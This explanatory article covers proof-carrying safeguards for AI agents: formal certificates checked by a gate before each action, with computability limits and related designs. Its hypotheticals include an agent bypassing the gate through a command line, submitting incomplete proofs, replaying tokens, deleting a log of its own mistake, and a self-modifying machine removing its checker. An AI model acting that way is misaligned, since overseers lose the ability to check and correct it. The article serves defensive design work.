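# Proof-of-alignment tokens: requiring a formal proof that each AI agent decision is safe

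## What a proof-of-alignment token would have to contain

A proof-of-alignment token is a proposed safeguard for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software, for example by editing files, sending messages, moving money or operating machines. Before any decision took effect, the agent would have to present a certificate showing that the decision stays within a stated safety boundary. A computer would check the certificate and block the decision if the check failed.

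"Proof-of-alignment token" names a proposal with no agreed definition or technical standard, and most people who build similar schemes call them something else. *ERC: Formal Governance Proof Registry for Autonomous Agents*, a draft posted on a forum for Ethereum blockchain developers, describes a similar scheme. An agent would produce a "GovernanceProof" for each cycle of its operation and record it on the blockchain for others to verify. *Governing the Agent-to-Agent Economy of Trust via Progressive Decentralization* (2025) uses "token" differently. It proposes AgentBound Tokens, credentials that tie an agent to a permanent record of its behaviour and compliance. Such a record doesn't prove that the agent's next decision is safe, which a proof-of-alignment token would have to do.

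### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A specification states in a formal language what must hold. "Do not damage the user's files" is not a specification, because no calculation settles whether a given deletion counts as damage. "Delete no file outside the folder /scratch" can become one once someone formally defines "file", "folder" and "deletion". Translating the original intention into formal language usually loses some of it, and no later step recovers what was lost, because a proof can only be about the formal statement.

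A formal proof is a list of steps that ends in the statement being proved. Each step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a rule of the logic. The rules depend only on the form of the statements, so a program called a proof checker can test each step. People usually write formal proofs in a proof assistant, an editor built around a checker. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are well-known examples.

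The trusted base of a scheme is everything that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. It includes the proof checker but not the person or system that found the proof. This is the main attraction of the idea, because it lets an untrusted AI system supply a proof that anyone can check.

That division of labour is useful because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. With k symbols there are kⁿ strings of length n, and the searcher has to find one of the few that work, whereas the checker reads only a single string. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), whose proposal comes closest to the token, cites a checker for the Metamath language that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The paper also explains why splitting a problem helps the searcher. With two symbols, a proof of length 2n lies among 2²ⁿ strings, whereas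 two separate proofs of length n lie among 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20 that is about a trillion candidates against about two million. A long proof still takes a long time to check, though, and nothing guarantees that a short one exists.

A checker can also accept an incomplete proof. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof so that people can work on unfinished arguments, and an agent could submit a certificate with "sorry" in place of the hard part. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, therefore counts a certificate as valid only if it meets two conditions. Lean's core must accept it, and the full list of axioms it depends on must contain only Lean's three standard axioms and assumptions that the designer has declared by name. Of the 46 declarations that Koomullil audited this way, 17 needed no axioms. The other 29 needed the standard axioms,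 declared assumptions, or both, and some of the declared assumptions concern the output of machine-learning models. The audit does not remove these assumptions, but it lets readers see them and reject them.

### The parts of a scheme

Suppose the token is to show that an action has acceptable effects. Write s for the present state of the system, a for the action, and S for the safety boundary, the set of states that the specification allows. The scheme then needs a world model, a formal description of what an action can do to its surroundings. Write T(s, a) for the set of all states that, according to the world model, could follow if the agent did a in state s. The proof obligation, the exact statement that needs a proof before the action may go ahead, is:

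for every s′ in T(s, a), s′ is in S.

This requirement is demanding because the proof has to cover every possible case. If a deletion can fail halfway, that includes the half-finished deletion. If the agent does not know the exact state, it includes every state compatible with what the agent has observed.

A proof producer, which may be the agent itself or a separate program, looks for a proof of this statement, and the checker tests the result. A gate executes the action only if the check passes. In one recent design, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a tool call without its own valid proof does not run. The gate is useful only under complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through it. If an agent must prove each deletion to the gate but can also open a command line with the same permissions, it can delete files there without a proof.

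So the trusted base is much larger than a 300-line checker. *PACE* (2026) describes a system that controls which tools a language-model agent may use. Its guarantee about irreversible actions depends on the system translating the user's request correctly, labeling each tool's effects correctly, running sound validators and mediating every tool call. An error in any of these could let a harmful action through even when the required checks pass.

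Designers also need to define the boundary carefully. A gate can always refuse an action, and for a file system this is harmless because the files stay where they are. But if an agent flying a drone cannot prove any available manoeuvre safe, refusing them all leaves the drone without control. For such machines, designers have to choose S so that every state in it has at least one safe next move, and prove that it does.

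Finally, the token has to be tied to one action, one state and one time, because a valid proof can be copied and reused. Suppose an agent proves on Monday that an old file is safe to delete, and on Tuesday the user saves new work under the same name. Unless the token specifies the state of the file, Monday's proof will still pass on Tuesday and allow the agent to delete the new work.

Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, a scheme in which a computer must prove that it may read a file on a server, dealt with the time element inside the logic. The signer puts a condition in front of the statement F:

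(now(server) < T) → F.

The server can infer F from the signed statement only until its clock reaches T, when the statement's condition becomes false. The requester has to learn how far the two clocks differ, or the proof may have expired by the time it arrives. A copied proof would still work before expiry unless it includes a one-time number and the gate keeps a list of the numbers it has already seen. *PACE* handles the state behind a decision by including it in the certificate, along with every input to the decision, and a verifier reruns the checks from that record.

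### A token for one deletion

Suppose an agent clears space on a shared disk. The specification allows it to delete a file only if the file is in /scratch, belongs to the user who started the agent, and has not been modified for thirty days. At 14:02 the agent requests deletion of /scratch/run7.log. A token for this request might have the following fields.

| Field | Content for this request | What could go wrong without it |
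|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete /scratch/run7.log, with the disk's internal number for the file | The agent uses the token on another file |
| Requester | Identity of the agent and of the user it acts for | Another program uses the token |
| State | Folder, owner, date of last change and a digital fingerprint of the contents, as of 14:02 | The proof relies on facts that no longer hold |
| Specification | Fingerprint of the current deletion rules | The proof satisfies an older, laxer set of rules |
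| World model | Fingerprint of the formal description of "delete" | The proof relies on a convenient account of what deletion does |
| Proof obligation | In every state that can follow, this file at most is missing, and it met the three conditions | The agent proves something true and irrelevant |
| Proof | The steps, with the axioms they use | The gate has only the agent's word |
| Expiry | 14:03 by the gate's clock | The agent keeps the token for later |
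| One-time number | A number the gate has not seen before | The agent uses the token twice within the minute |
| Signatures | From the agent, and from the component that read the file's details | Somebody invents the facts |

The gate, rather than the agent, has to compute the proof obligation from the action, the specification and the world model, and then check whether the proof matches it. The facts in the state field should likewise come from a component that the agent cannot influence. Because the file might change between the check and the deletion, the gate has to lock it or compare its fingerprint again just before the deletion.

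*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) gives a similar list for agents in general. Its certificate has five parts: a standard description of the action, receipts from the stages of the run, records of who approved it, data for replaying the decision, and data that protect the certificate against tampering. Most of this serves accountability, because it would let an auditor reconstruct who allowed what. But a certificate could include all those receipts without containing a formal proof.

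Deleting a single file does not require a formal proof, because an ordinary program could check the folder, owner and date in a few lines. A proof is more useful when the agent asks to run a two-hundred-line script that builds file names as it runs. Establishing that the script never touches a file outside the rules requires reasoning about every execution path. A proof can record that reasoning in a form that the gate can check without repeating the work.

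Even in the small example, a valid proof can accompany a bad result. On many systems, a folder can be a link to another folder. If /scratch/old is a link to somebody's home folder, deleting /scratch/old/run7.log removes a file outside /scratch. If the world model leaves out links, there can still be a valid proof that this cannot happen.

### Four things a token might certify

The token described so far concerns the effects of an action. Other schemes use the word "proof" for quite different claims, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

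A proof about effects shows that every state that is possible under the world model after the action stays within the boundary. It does not cover how the agent chose the action. Koomullil distinguishes computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification given certain inputs, from semantic verification, which would show that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct. Semantic verification would need a formal account of the world, and Koomullil does not attempt it.

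A proof about a trained network concerns the function that its weights compute. For example, it might show that changing an image by less than a certain amount never alters the network's answer. Such a proof covers a whole range of inputs, so it gives a stronger guarantee than any number of tests on single images. It does not cover the effects of the network's output.

Cryptographers can also prove that a computation ran as claimed, using either signed evidence from special hardware (attestation) or a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses cryptographic evidence to show that a particular safety filter, open to public inspection, ran before an agent gave its response. The filter may have run as claimed and still missed the danger, and the paper explicitly warns against advertising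 this evidence as a proof of safety.

The remaining option is a proof that the agent's reasoning or aims are acceptable. In the deletion example, suppose that run7.log is the only record of a mistake the agent made six weeks ago, and that the agent wants to delete it for that reason. The file is in the right folder, has the right owner and is old enough, so a proof about the deletion's effects would succeed. A proof about some property of the network would be irrelevant, and a cryptographic record would confirm that every filter ran. Only a proof about the agent's reasons could distinguish this deletion from routine housekeeping.

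Alignment usually means that a system's aims and conduct fit what people want, whether or not there is a gate around the system. Most of the proposals behind the token are designed not to depend on alignment. Tegmark and Omohundro regard training models towards human preferences as valuable but inadequate, and they recommend proofs because a checker can validate them whether or not the AI that wrote them is aligned. In a later essay, *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro contrasts alignment, by which models constrain themselves, with software around the model that checks each proposed action.

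Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, use "alignment" more loosely, for the relation between the authority that an action exercises and the authority that the user granted. They argue that this relation is absent from the text the model sees, so training cannot instill it and something outside the model has to enforce it. "Proof of alignment" would be a fair name for the deletion token in their sense, but it is misleading in the usual sense, because an agent with thoroughly bad aims could repeatedly obtain valid tokens.

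### From proof-carrying code to provable contracts

The idea began in the 1990s with a problem in operating systems. An application may need to install a small program in the kernel, the privileged core of the system, for instance to pick out the network packets meant for it. A fault in that program could corrupt the whole machine. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) required the program's supplier to attach a proof that the program was safe.

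One of their examples has a kernel that keeps a table about running programs. Each entry has a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word, and a program may alter the data word of its own entry only if the tag is not zero. With r for the address of the entry, the core of the formal version is

readable(r) ∧ readable(r + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → writable(r + 8)).

Necula and Lee then described the processor as an abstract machine that, unlike the real one, halts whenever a program accesses memory without permission. A program is safe if it never halts for that reason. A simple procedure works backwards from the last instruction to build a formula, the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that every memory check would succeed. Anyone with a proof of the formula can run the program on the real processor without the checks. In a proof-of-alignment token, the abstract machine corresponds to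 the world model and the verification condition to the proof obligation.

Checking the proof for a packet filter took between 1 and 3 milliseconds and was done only once, after which the filter ran with no safety checks. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula reported that these filters were ten times faster than equivalents in the established packet-filter language, which an interpreter had to execute step by step. The kernel did not need to know who had written a filter. If somebody tampered with the code or the proof, either the check would fail or the altered program would still be safe. Necula also had both the supplier and the kernel compute the verification condition, so that the supplier could not substitute one that was easier to prove.

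Producing the proofs was the hard part. Necula and Lee generated them automatically for short filters without loops, but named automation as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. Necula doubted that the method would scale to programs of realistic size unless compilers produced the proofs as they translated the code.

A proof of this kind covers every run of a program that starts from the agreed conditions, so the host only has to check it once. A token for a single decision stops being valid as soon as the state changes, so the agent needs a new one each time. Memory safety is also unusually well suited to proof, because the processor's manual already contains nearly everything needed to build the model.

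Appel and Felten attached the proof to a request instead of a program. In their example, Alice asks a file server to let her read a file called foo. The server's policy supplies three premises: Charlie is a trusted certification authority, a certain key belongs to Charlie, and Alice "controls" the reading of foo, meaning "if Alice says to read foo, then read foo". The remaining premises are two digitally signed statements, one from Charlie that another key belongs to Alice and one from Alice requesting to read foo. Charlie's signature establishes that the key is Alice's, her signature establishes that she made the request, and the policy then allows the server to grant it. The theorem took 84 words and its proof took 123.

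Their logic is so expressive that no algorithm can decide every request. The server still has to answer, so they require the client to find a proof, which the server only checks. The logical rules took up 46 lines, excluding arithmetic, and the checking algorithm took up 1,540. Bauer, Schneider and Felten later used the idea, which they called proof-carrying authorization, to build a working access-control system, described in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*.

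This is much closer to a token, because it covers a single request, carries signatures and has an expiry date. It also shows why a token needs cryptography when Necula's programs did not. Logic alone can establish that a program uses memory safely, but someone has to vouch for the fact that Alice sent a request. The scheme doesn't account for the effects of granting that request. "Read foo" is only a symbol in the logic, so the proof establishes that Alice has permission to read the file but not whether her reading it would cause harm.

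Tegmark and Omohundro focus on the effects of actions. Their "provable contracts" are rules in secure hardware that check compliance with a formal specification before a physical action takes place. Without a proof of safety, a DNA synthesiser would not run and a drone would not take off. Other contracts would govern how people may change the contracts. In Omohundro's later description, provable contracts work the same way as proof-of-alignment tokens. Each participant proposes an action with a proof that it meets the contract, and the contract executes the action if and only if the proof is valid.

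The 2023 paper also demands that powerful deployed AI itself be proof-carrying code. Its authors consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect AI to help convert what the networks have learned into ordinary programs with proofs. A reader can accept the gate without accepting this conversion, because the gate needs only a proof about the proposed action, which a network that nobody understands could in principle supply. The Decoder's summary of the paper, *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof*, stressed the gate, which requires a proof of safety at each step before the system may act.

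Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing short of a formal proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This inference is right for a fully specified computer. It is weaker for a laboratory or a city, where a missing proof shows only that the description fails to rule out a violation, and the fault may lie in the description. The reverse error is worse, since a description that omits something can yield a proof of safety for an unsafe system. Tegmark and Omohundro grant that some components of their plan do not exist yet. These would have to include a formal account of which DNA sequences are "safe for humans".

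Later advocates have taken up different parts of the plan. *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems*, a 2024 position paper whose authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, generalises it to any combination of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Miyazono's *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* (2025) deals mainly with software, where too few people know how to write specifications and proofs, and suggests that AI could soon write them.

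Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, applies the idea to today's agents, which have leaked data and made unauthorised purchases. Meijer argues that no action should go ahead until a formal check has shown it to be safe. In his design, an automatic solver checks the agent's plan against formal business rules, so the agent doesn't have to write a proof. This makes the trusted base larger unless the solver also outputs a proof that a small checker can test. Without that proof, everyone has to rely on the solver itself, a far bigger program than the few-hundred-line checker that makes proof checking attractive.

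## What computability theory rules out, and what it leaves possible

Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every program. A gate does not have to do this. It has to rule out every forbidden deletion before it lets an agent run a particular program, such as the two-hundred-line clean-up script. The theorems are correct, but they don't show that a gate cannot work, although some writers infer from them that nobody could reliably contain a very capable AI system.

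### From the halting problem to a forbidden action

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If such an algorithm D existed, we could number all programs and write a program G that takes a number n and uses D to check whether program n would stop on input n. G then runs for ever if D's answer is "stops", and stops if D's answer is "runs for ever". G is itself a program, so it has a number. When G receives its own number as input, it does the opposite of what D predicted, which contradicts the assumption that D is always correct, so D cannot exist.

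If a program eventually stops, running it will confirm this, but no general method can confirm that a program never stops. Running such a method alongside the program would always determine whether the program stops, and no procedure can do that for every program.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this result to AI, and a journal published the paper in 2021. Their argument turns any halting question into a question about harm:

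1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write a new program P that runs M on w in isolation, so that nothing M does reaches the outside world. If M stops, P then performs the forbidden action.
3. P performs the forbidden action exactly when M stops on w.
4. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it will ever perform the forbidden action. Its answer about P would also tell us whether M stops on w.
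5. M and w could be anything, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The argument works even when harm is perfectly defined. Alfonseca and colleagues assume such a definition, and the forbidden action can be as specific as deleting one particular file.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines a superintelligent machine as one that can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. Such a machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it when it would harm people and lets it act when it would not. No algorithm can do this for every program, so the paper concludes that containment is impossible. This conclusion depends heavily on the requirement to let the machine act when it is harmless. A strategy that always stops the machine would prevent it from harming anyone, but it fails the definition because it also blocks harmless programs.

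Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of program behavior that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should, or whether it ever leaves a stated safe set. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a script contains the word "delete", which a simple search can determine.

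### What a certificate can confirm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a situation very close to a token. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. Each verdict needs a certificate that a checker can test in finite time, though the search for a certificate may take for ever. Pérez-Acle asks whether both rulebooks can cover every program they should, and gets these answers for three requirements:

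| Requirement | Can certificates confirm every violation? | Can certificates confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A certificate that a program performs the forbidden operation need only state how many steps the program takes to do so, because the checker can run it for that long. But the program P above is safe exactly when M never stops, so a rulebook that certified every safe program would also certify every program that never stops.

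For confidentiality, suppose the secret is a single bit and an observer sees what the program publishes but not when. A program that runs M and publishes the secret if M stops is compliant exactly when M never stops. A second program publishes a zero immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs M first and publishes a zero only if M stops. This program leaks the secret exactly when M never stops, because its report then contains a zero if the secret is 0 and stays empty if the secret is 1. Someone looking at the empty report cannot tell whether a zero will still appear.

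For similar reasons, no sound proof system can prove that every responsive program is responsive, or that every unresponsive program is unresponsive. On request number n, a program can run M for n steps, answer if M is still going, and hang if M has stopped. It answers every request exactly when M never stops. Another program can run M to the end before answering anything, so it answers no requests exactly when M never stops.

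Pérez-Acle also proves that certificates can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour if and only if some finite record of that behaviour establishes compliance and nothing the program does later can undo it. "Publish a signed notice before acting" meets this condition, and Pérez-Acle advises rule-writers to phrase rules this way where possible. Most safety boundaries can't be rewritten like that because they require that something never happen.

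Nobody can currently write a safety certificate for a short program based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds an exception. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, the program passed every test, up to a million steps. A control program used the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and the same kind of test caught it at step 1,001. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would make a certificate possible. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it excludes only a single system of certificates that covers every safe program.

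Every sound checker, meaning one that never certifies an unsafe program, fails to certify some safe program that is a constant number of bits longer than the checker itself. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. If the checker certified the program, the program would perform the operation, and the checker would be unsound. A sound checker therefore never certifies it, so the search never ends and the program is safe. Löb's theorem, which restricts what an agent can prove about its own proofs, also relies on this kind of self-reference. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, of 64 to 409 characters, by adding fewer than 950 characters to each. No checker certified its program, and no program performed the forbidden operation within 100,000 steps.

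Adding the missing program to the rulebook by hand would not help, because the enlarged rulebook would leave out another. This hardly matters to the owner of a gate, who loses nothing by blocking a program that only looks for its own certificate.

### Time limits

A gate can prevent programs from running forever by stopping each one after T steps. Whether a program performs the forbidden operation within T steps is decidable, because the gate can run it in a sandbox for that long and check. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can do much better than running the program in the worst case.

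The proof again uses a program that contradicts the checker. The program runs the checker on its own code, then performs the forbidden operation if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". The verdict is therefore wrong whenever the checker finishes early enough for the program to act on it within T steps. If the machine can simulate programs efficiently, a correct checker needs at least T/c steps on this program, where c is a constant that depends on the checker. The program can be very short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of T. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers against programs written this way, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated all T steps was right every time, while the other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the steps and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

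The same reasoning answers the objection that real computers are finite. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ configurations, so if it runs for 2ᵐ steps without doing anything forbidden, it has started to repeat itself and will never do so. But one kilobyte of memory allows 2⁸¹⁹² configurations, so although this check could settle the question in principle, it would take far too long to run.

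These bounds apply to a checker that works without help, but a token's checker receives a proof, which might be much faster to check than the program is to run. Pérez-Acle notes, however, that short, quickly checked certificates for every safe and every unsafe program under a time limit would settle an open question in complexity theory. They would put every problem solvable in exponential time into NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checked proofs. So tokens may be short and quick to check for many programs, but nobody can promise this for all of them.

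To see how often the difficulty arises without an adversary, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6% were unsafe. A test that stopped after 8 steps wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs of length 24, and one that stopped after 32 steps wrongly passed 0.2%. At 64 steps the test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and from 128 steps it missed none. These counts exclude programs whose status was unresolved.

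For confidentiality, however, tests longer than 64 steps did not reduce the errors further, and the test still refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on length. Pérez-Acle examined the compliant programs refused at 1,024 and 4,096 steps. Every one published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other wherever the test stopped.

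Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction arises in adversarial programs rather than typical ones. That is fair for these programs, which are random strings of instructions for a toy machine, but the software that agents write is not random. A backup script, for example, may delete nothing until its thirtieth day. An untrusted agent may also delay a violation on purpose, and such agents are the reason for having a gate.

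### Gates that may refuse

A gate does not have to sort every program correctly. Let P be the set of all permitted programs and O the smaller set of programs that the gate must admit if it is to be useful. Pérez-Acle shows that the gate can do its job with any set A for which

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

provided that an algorithm can decide whether a program belongs to A. If the gate may leave a program waiting indefinitely, it is enough that a procedure eventually confirms each member of A. The programs in P but outside A are safe ones that the gate turns away.

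The Linux kernel has such a gate for small extension programs, called eBPF programs. Its verifier admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code works on the same principle, except that the program's supplier finds the proof. A gate that requires a proof does not have to solve the halting problem. It rejects the Goldbach program because it receives no valid proof, without deciding anything about what the program does. It also rejects programs written to contradict it, so they do no damage.

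A sound test rejects some safe programs, and how many depends on how crude the test is. Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine with three, four and five states and compared the exact answer with a simple rule that admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For the corresponding confidentiality rule, which forbids all publication, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Better methods reject far fewer safe programs. Sound methods that could abstain settled 98.2% of cases for the forbidden operation, without an error, across all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions.

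An agent can choose what it submits, so neither figure is a forecast for agents. If it cannot prove that its clean-up script is safe, it can write another that does the same work, perhaps by first making a fixed list of files and then deleting only those. The theorems concern arbitrary programs, but an agent that needs a token has good reason to write programs it can prove safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate and reject this kind of answer. They grant that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as train schedulers. In their view, it cannot help with a superintelligence, which can run any program, has powerful sensors, and would have to work on problems like epidemics and climate change that no restricted program could handle. This is a good objection to proving something about the entire machine in advance. It has less force against requiring a proof for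 each action, because a machine that can compute anything may still have to submit its actions in a restricted form. How much useful work would fit that form is an empirical question outside computability theory.

### Stopping a run instead of predicting it

A gate can also monitor a program as it runs and stop it just before it breaks a rule, which requires no prediction. The Goldbach program could run under such a monitor indefinitely. If it ever found a counterexample and attempted the forbidden operation, the monitor would block the operation.

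*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes which rules a monitor can enforce on a running program. The monitor can use the steps taken so far and the step about to come, but not what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs. Schneider derives three conditions from these limits. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Once part of a run has broken the rule, nothing that follows can repair it. Any run that breaks the rule must do so within a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that something never happens.

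"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property, and Schneider enforces it with a two-state machine. The machine starts in a state that allows every action. When the program reads a file, the machine moves to a state that blocks sending. "Every customer who pays gets served" is a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens. A monitor cannot enforce it, because it can block the seller from doing anything except serving the customer after taking the money, but the seller can still do nothing.

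A monitor cannot enforce confidentiality exactly, for a different reason. Whether a published value reveals a secret depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages after the program reads the secret, but this also blocks some harmless messages.

Monitors cannot enforce even some safety properties. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property because an eleven-second wait violates it permanently, but a monitor cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. Schneider's result therefore gives an upper limit on what monitors can do. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) corrected and sharpened that result. According to Pérez-Acle's summary of the paper, analysis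 before execution can enforce exactly the rules that an algorithm can decide, and monitors can enforce at most the rules whose violations some procedure can confirm.

Schneider also assumes that the program cannot tamper with the monitor and that the monitor sees every relevant step (complete mediation). For the rule about messages, "send" must include every way of sending one, and Schneider warns that some of these may be deep inside the system.

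A proof is useful even if a monitor can block each bad deletion as the clean-up script attempts it. Before the script starts, a proof can show that it is safe, whereas a monitor may stop it halfway and leave the disk in a mess. A proof can also cover all possible runs at once. Schneider excludes theorem provers and proof-carrying code from the class of monitors for this reason, and leaves open how much power the extra information about those runs gives. Someone may be able to prove that a particular program keeps a secret or answers every request, which no monitor could enforce.

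Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts Schneider's question to gates that check an agent's tool calls, such as emails and payments, before they take effect. Ray requires the gate to block every violation and never interfere with a sequence of calls that follows the rules. Such a gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property, some sequence of calls satisfies it, and an algorithm can recognise the histories that have not yet broken it. The gate can therefore enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, but not a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A monitor could enforce the confirmation rule if it could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived, but Ray's gate has to decide immediately, and a payment cannot be recalled.

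The result also assumes that the gate has correct answers to the factual questions in the rule. For a rule against emailing personal data to strangers, something has to judge whether a message contains personal data, and Ray treats that judgment as fallible. The theorem then guarantees only that the gate applies the rule correctly to the judgments it receives.

### Bounded domains

Some developers of formal gates reply that the halting problem is irrelevant to working agents. They argue that trading rules, drug interactions and deployment policies form finite lists, so a solver can check any action against them in a fraction of a second.

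This is right when the action is also simple. A transfer has a recipient, an amount and a date, and comparing these with a limit takes a few operations. But a finite list of rules doesn't make a question decidable. Each of Pérez-Acle's three requirements fits on one line. Financial regulations are also finite, but if an agent submits a trading program instead of a single trade, the gate again has to check everything that program might do.

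The language of the rules matters as well. Ray considers rules that keep running counts. If a rule may use two counters that can go down as well as up, no algorithm can always determine whether the rule is trivial. An algorithm can always determine this if the counters only go up, as in spending limits, and the rule treats each recipient separately. So developers need to restrict both the form of the actions and the language of the rules. Every check then finishes, but developers can't use actions or rules that fall outside those restrictions.

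### Agents built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always satisfies a given test of its outputs. They propose restricting the agent itself by building it from components with known properties and, above all, ensuring that it always stops.

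A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, because the network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and trying them all would decide any computable question about the outputs. Turing's and Rice's theorems therefore don't rule out a proof about such a network. But an input of 100 characters at eight bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values, a number with 241 digits. That is too many to try one by one, so practical methods for trained networks have to avoid doing so.

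An agent makes many passes through a language model. The model produces text in a loop, and an agent program runs that loop inside another, calling tools and feeding the results back. Melo and colleagues recognise that such loops can remove the guarantee of halting. They suggest a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps, or a parameter inside the model that eventually forces it into a final state.

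Guaranteeing that an agent stops does not make its other properties decidable in general, contrary to Melo and colleagues' claim. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample. For a program M, let q be a program that, on input n, runs M for n steps and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. This program stops on every input, but it always outputs 0 exactly when M never stops. No algorithm can decide in general whether M ever stops, so none can decide in general whether programs like q always output 0. The claim does hold if the inputs also have a maximum length, as they do for Melo and colleagues' networks, because then there are only finitely many cases to check.

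That raises the drawback of the time limit again. Melo and colleagues suggest a bound of around 2⁸⁰ rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, to keep the analysis tractable, but counting to 2⁸⁰ at a billion steps a second would still take about 38 million years. They acknowledge that a decidable problem can still be intractable, and that a system guaranteed to halt can still be misaligned.

Another of their suggestions is weaker than the counter. They would give the system a utility function

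U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. They present this as a guarantee that the system halts. It is one only if the system really does maximise U, and whether a trained system pursues the objective it was given is the very question that they set out to make decidable. A counter outside the model works whatever the model pursues.

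The most practical proposal from Melo and colleagues is a filter. A judge function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless default. The filter doesn't require predicting what the model will do, only a judge function that always finishes and a default that is always acceptable. They identify the judge function as the main difficulty in practice, because somebody has to write down what counts as acceptable.

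The halting requirement also has to cover whatever the agent starts. An agent that stops after a thousand steps may already have scheduled a program to run every night, or started another agent that has no time limit. The gate therefore has to require a time limit, or a proof, for everything the agent launches.

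## Proofs about agents that change themselves or build others

An agent may decide to rewrite its own code, start a second agent to share the work, or install a faster proof checker. Unlike deleting a file, these decisions change which agents act or what checks their proofs, so a proof that one of them is safe has to cover actions that nobody has chosen yet.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, provided it first proves that the rewrite is an improvement. One part of the program interacts with its environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility is typically the total reward the program can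 expect over the rest of its life, taking into account the resources used for computing.

The searcher produces pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof. When it finds a proof that making the rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the program as it is, the machine makes the rewrite. The searcher can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "add axiom number n" or "apply rule k to lines m and n", so it cannot add an invalid step.

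If the machine leaves its program as it is, it continues the search, so the proof has to show that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for any alternative the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given the axioms and the available resources.

This proof obligation is about effects, but the proof must show higher utility rather than compliance with a safety boundary. If the utility function rewards the wrong thing, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement. A rewrite may also replace the proof searcher or, according to *2006* (2007), a short account of the same design, even destroy it. The machine would then have no proof check on later changes, so its last proof has to cover everything it does afterwards.

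The Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof is too long for its time and memory. Schmidhuber doesn't see this as a problem because he thinks people couldn't do much without a proof either, but engineers routinely adopt changes without proof because they pass tests.

### Löb's theorem

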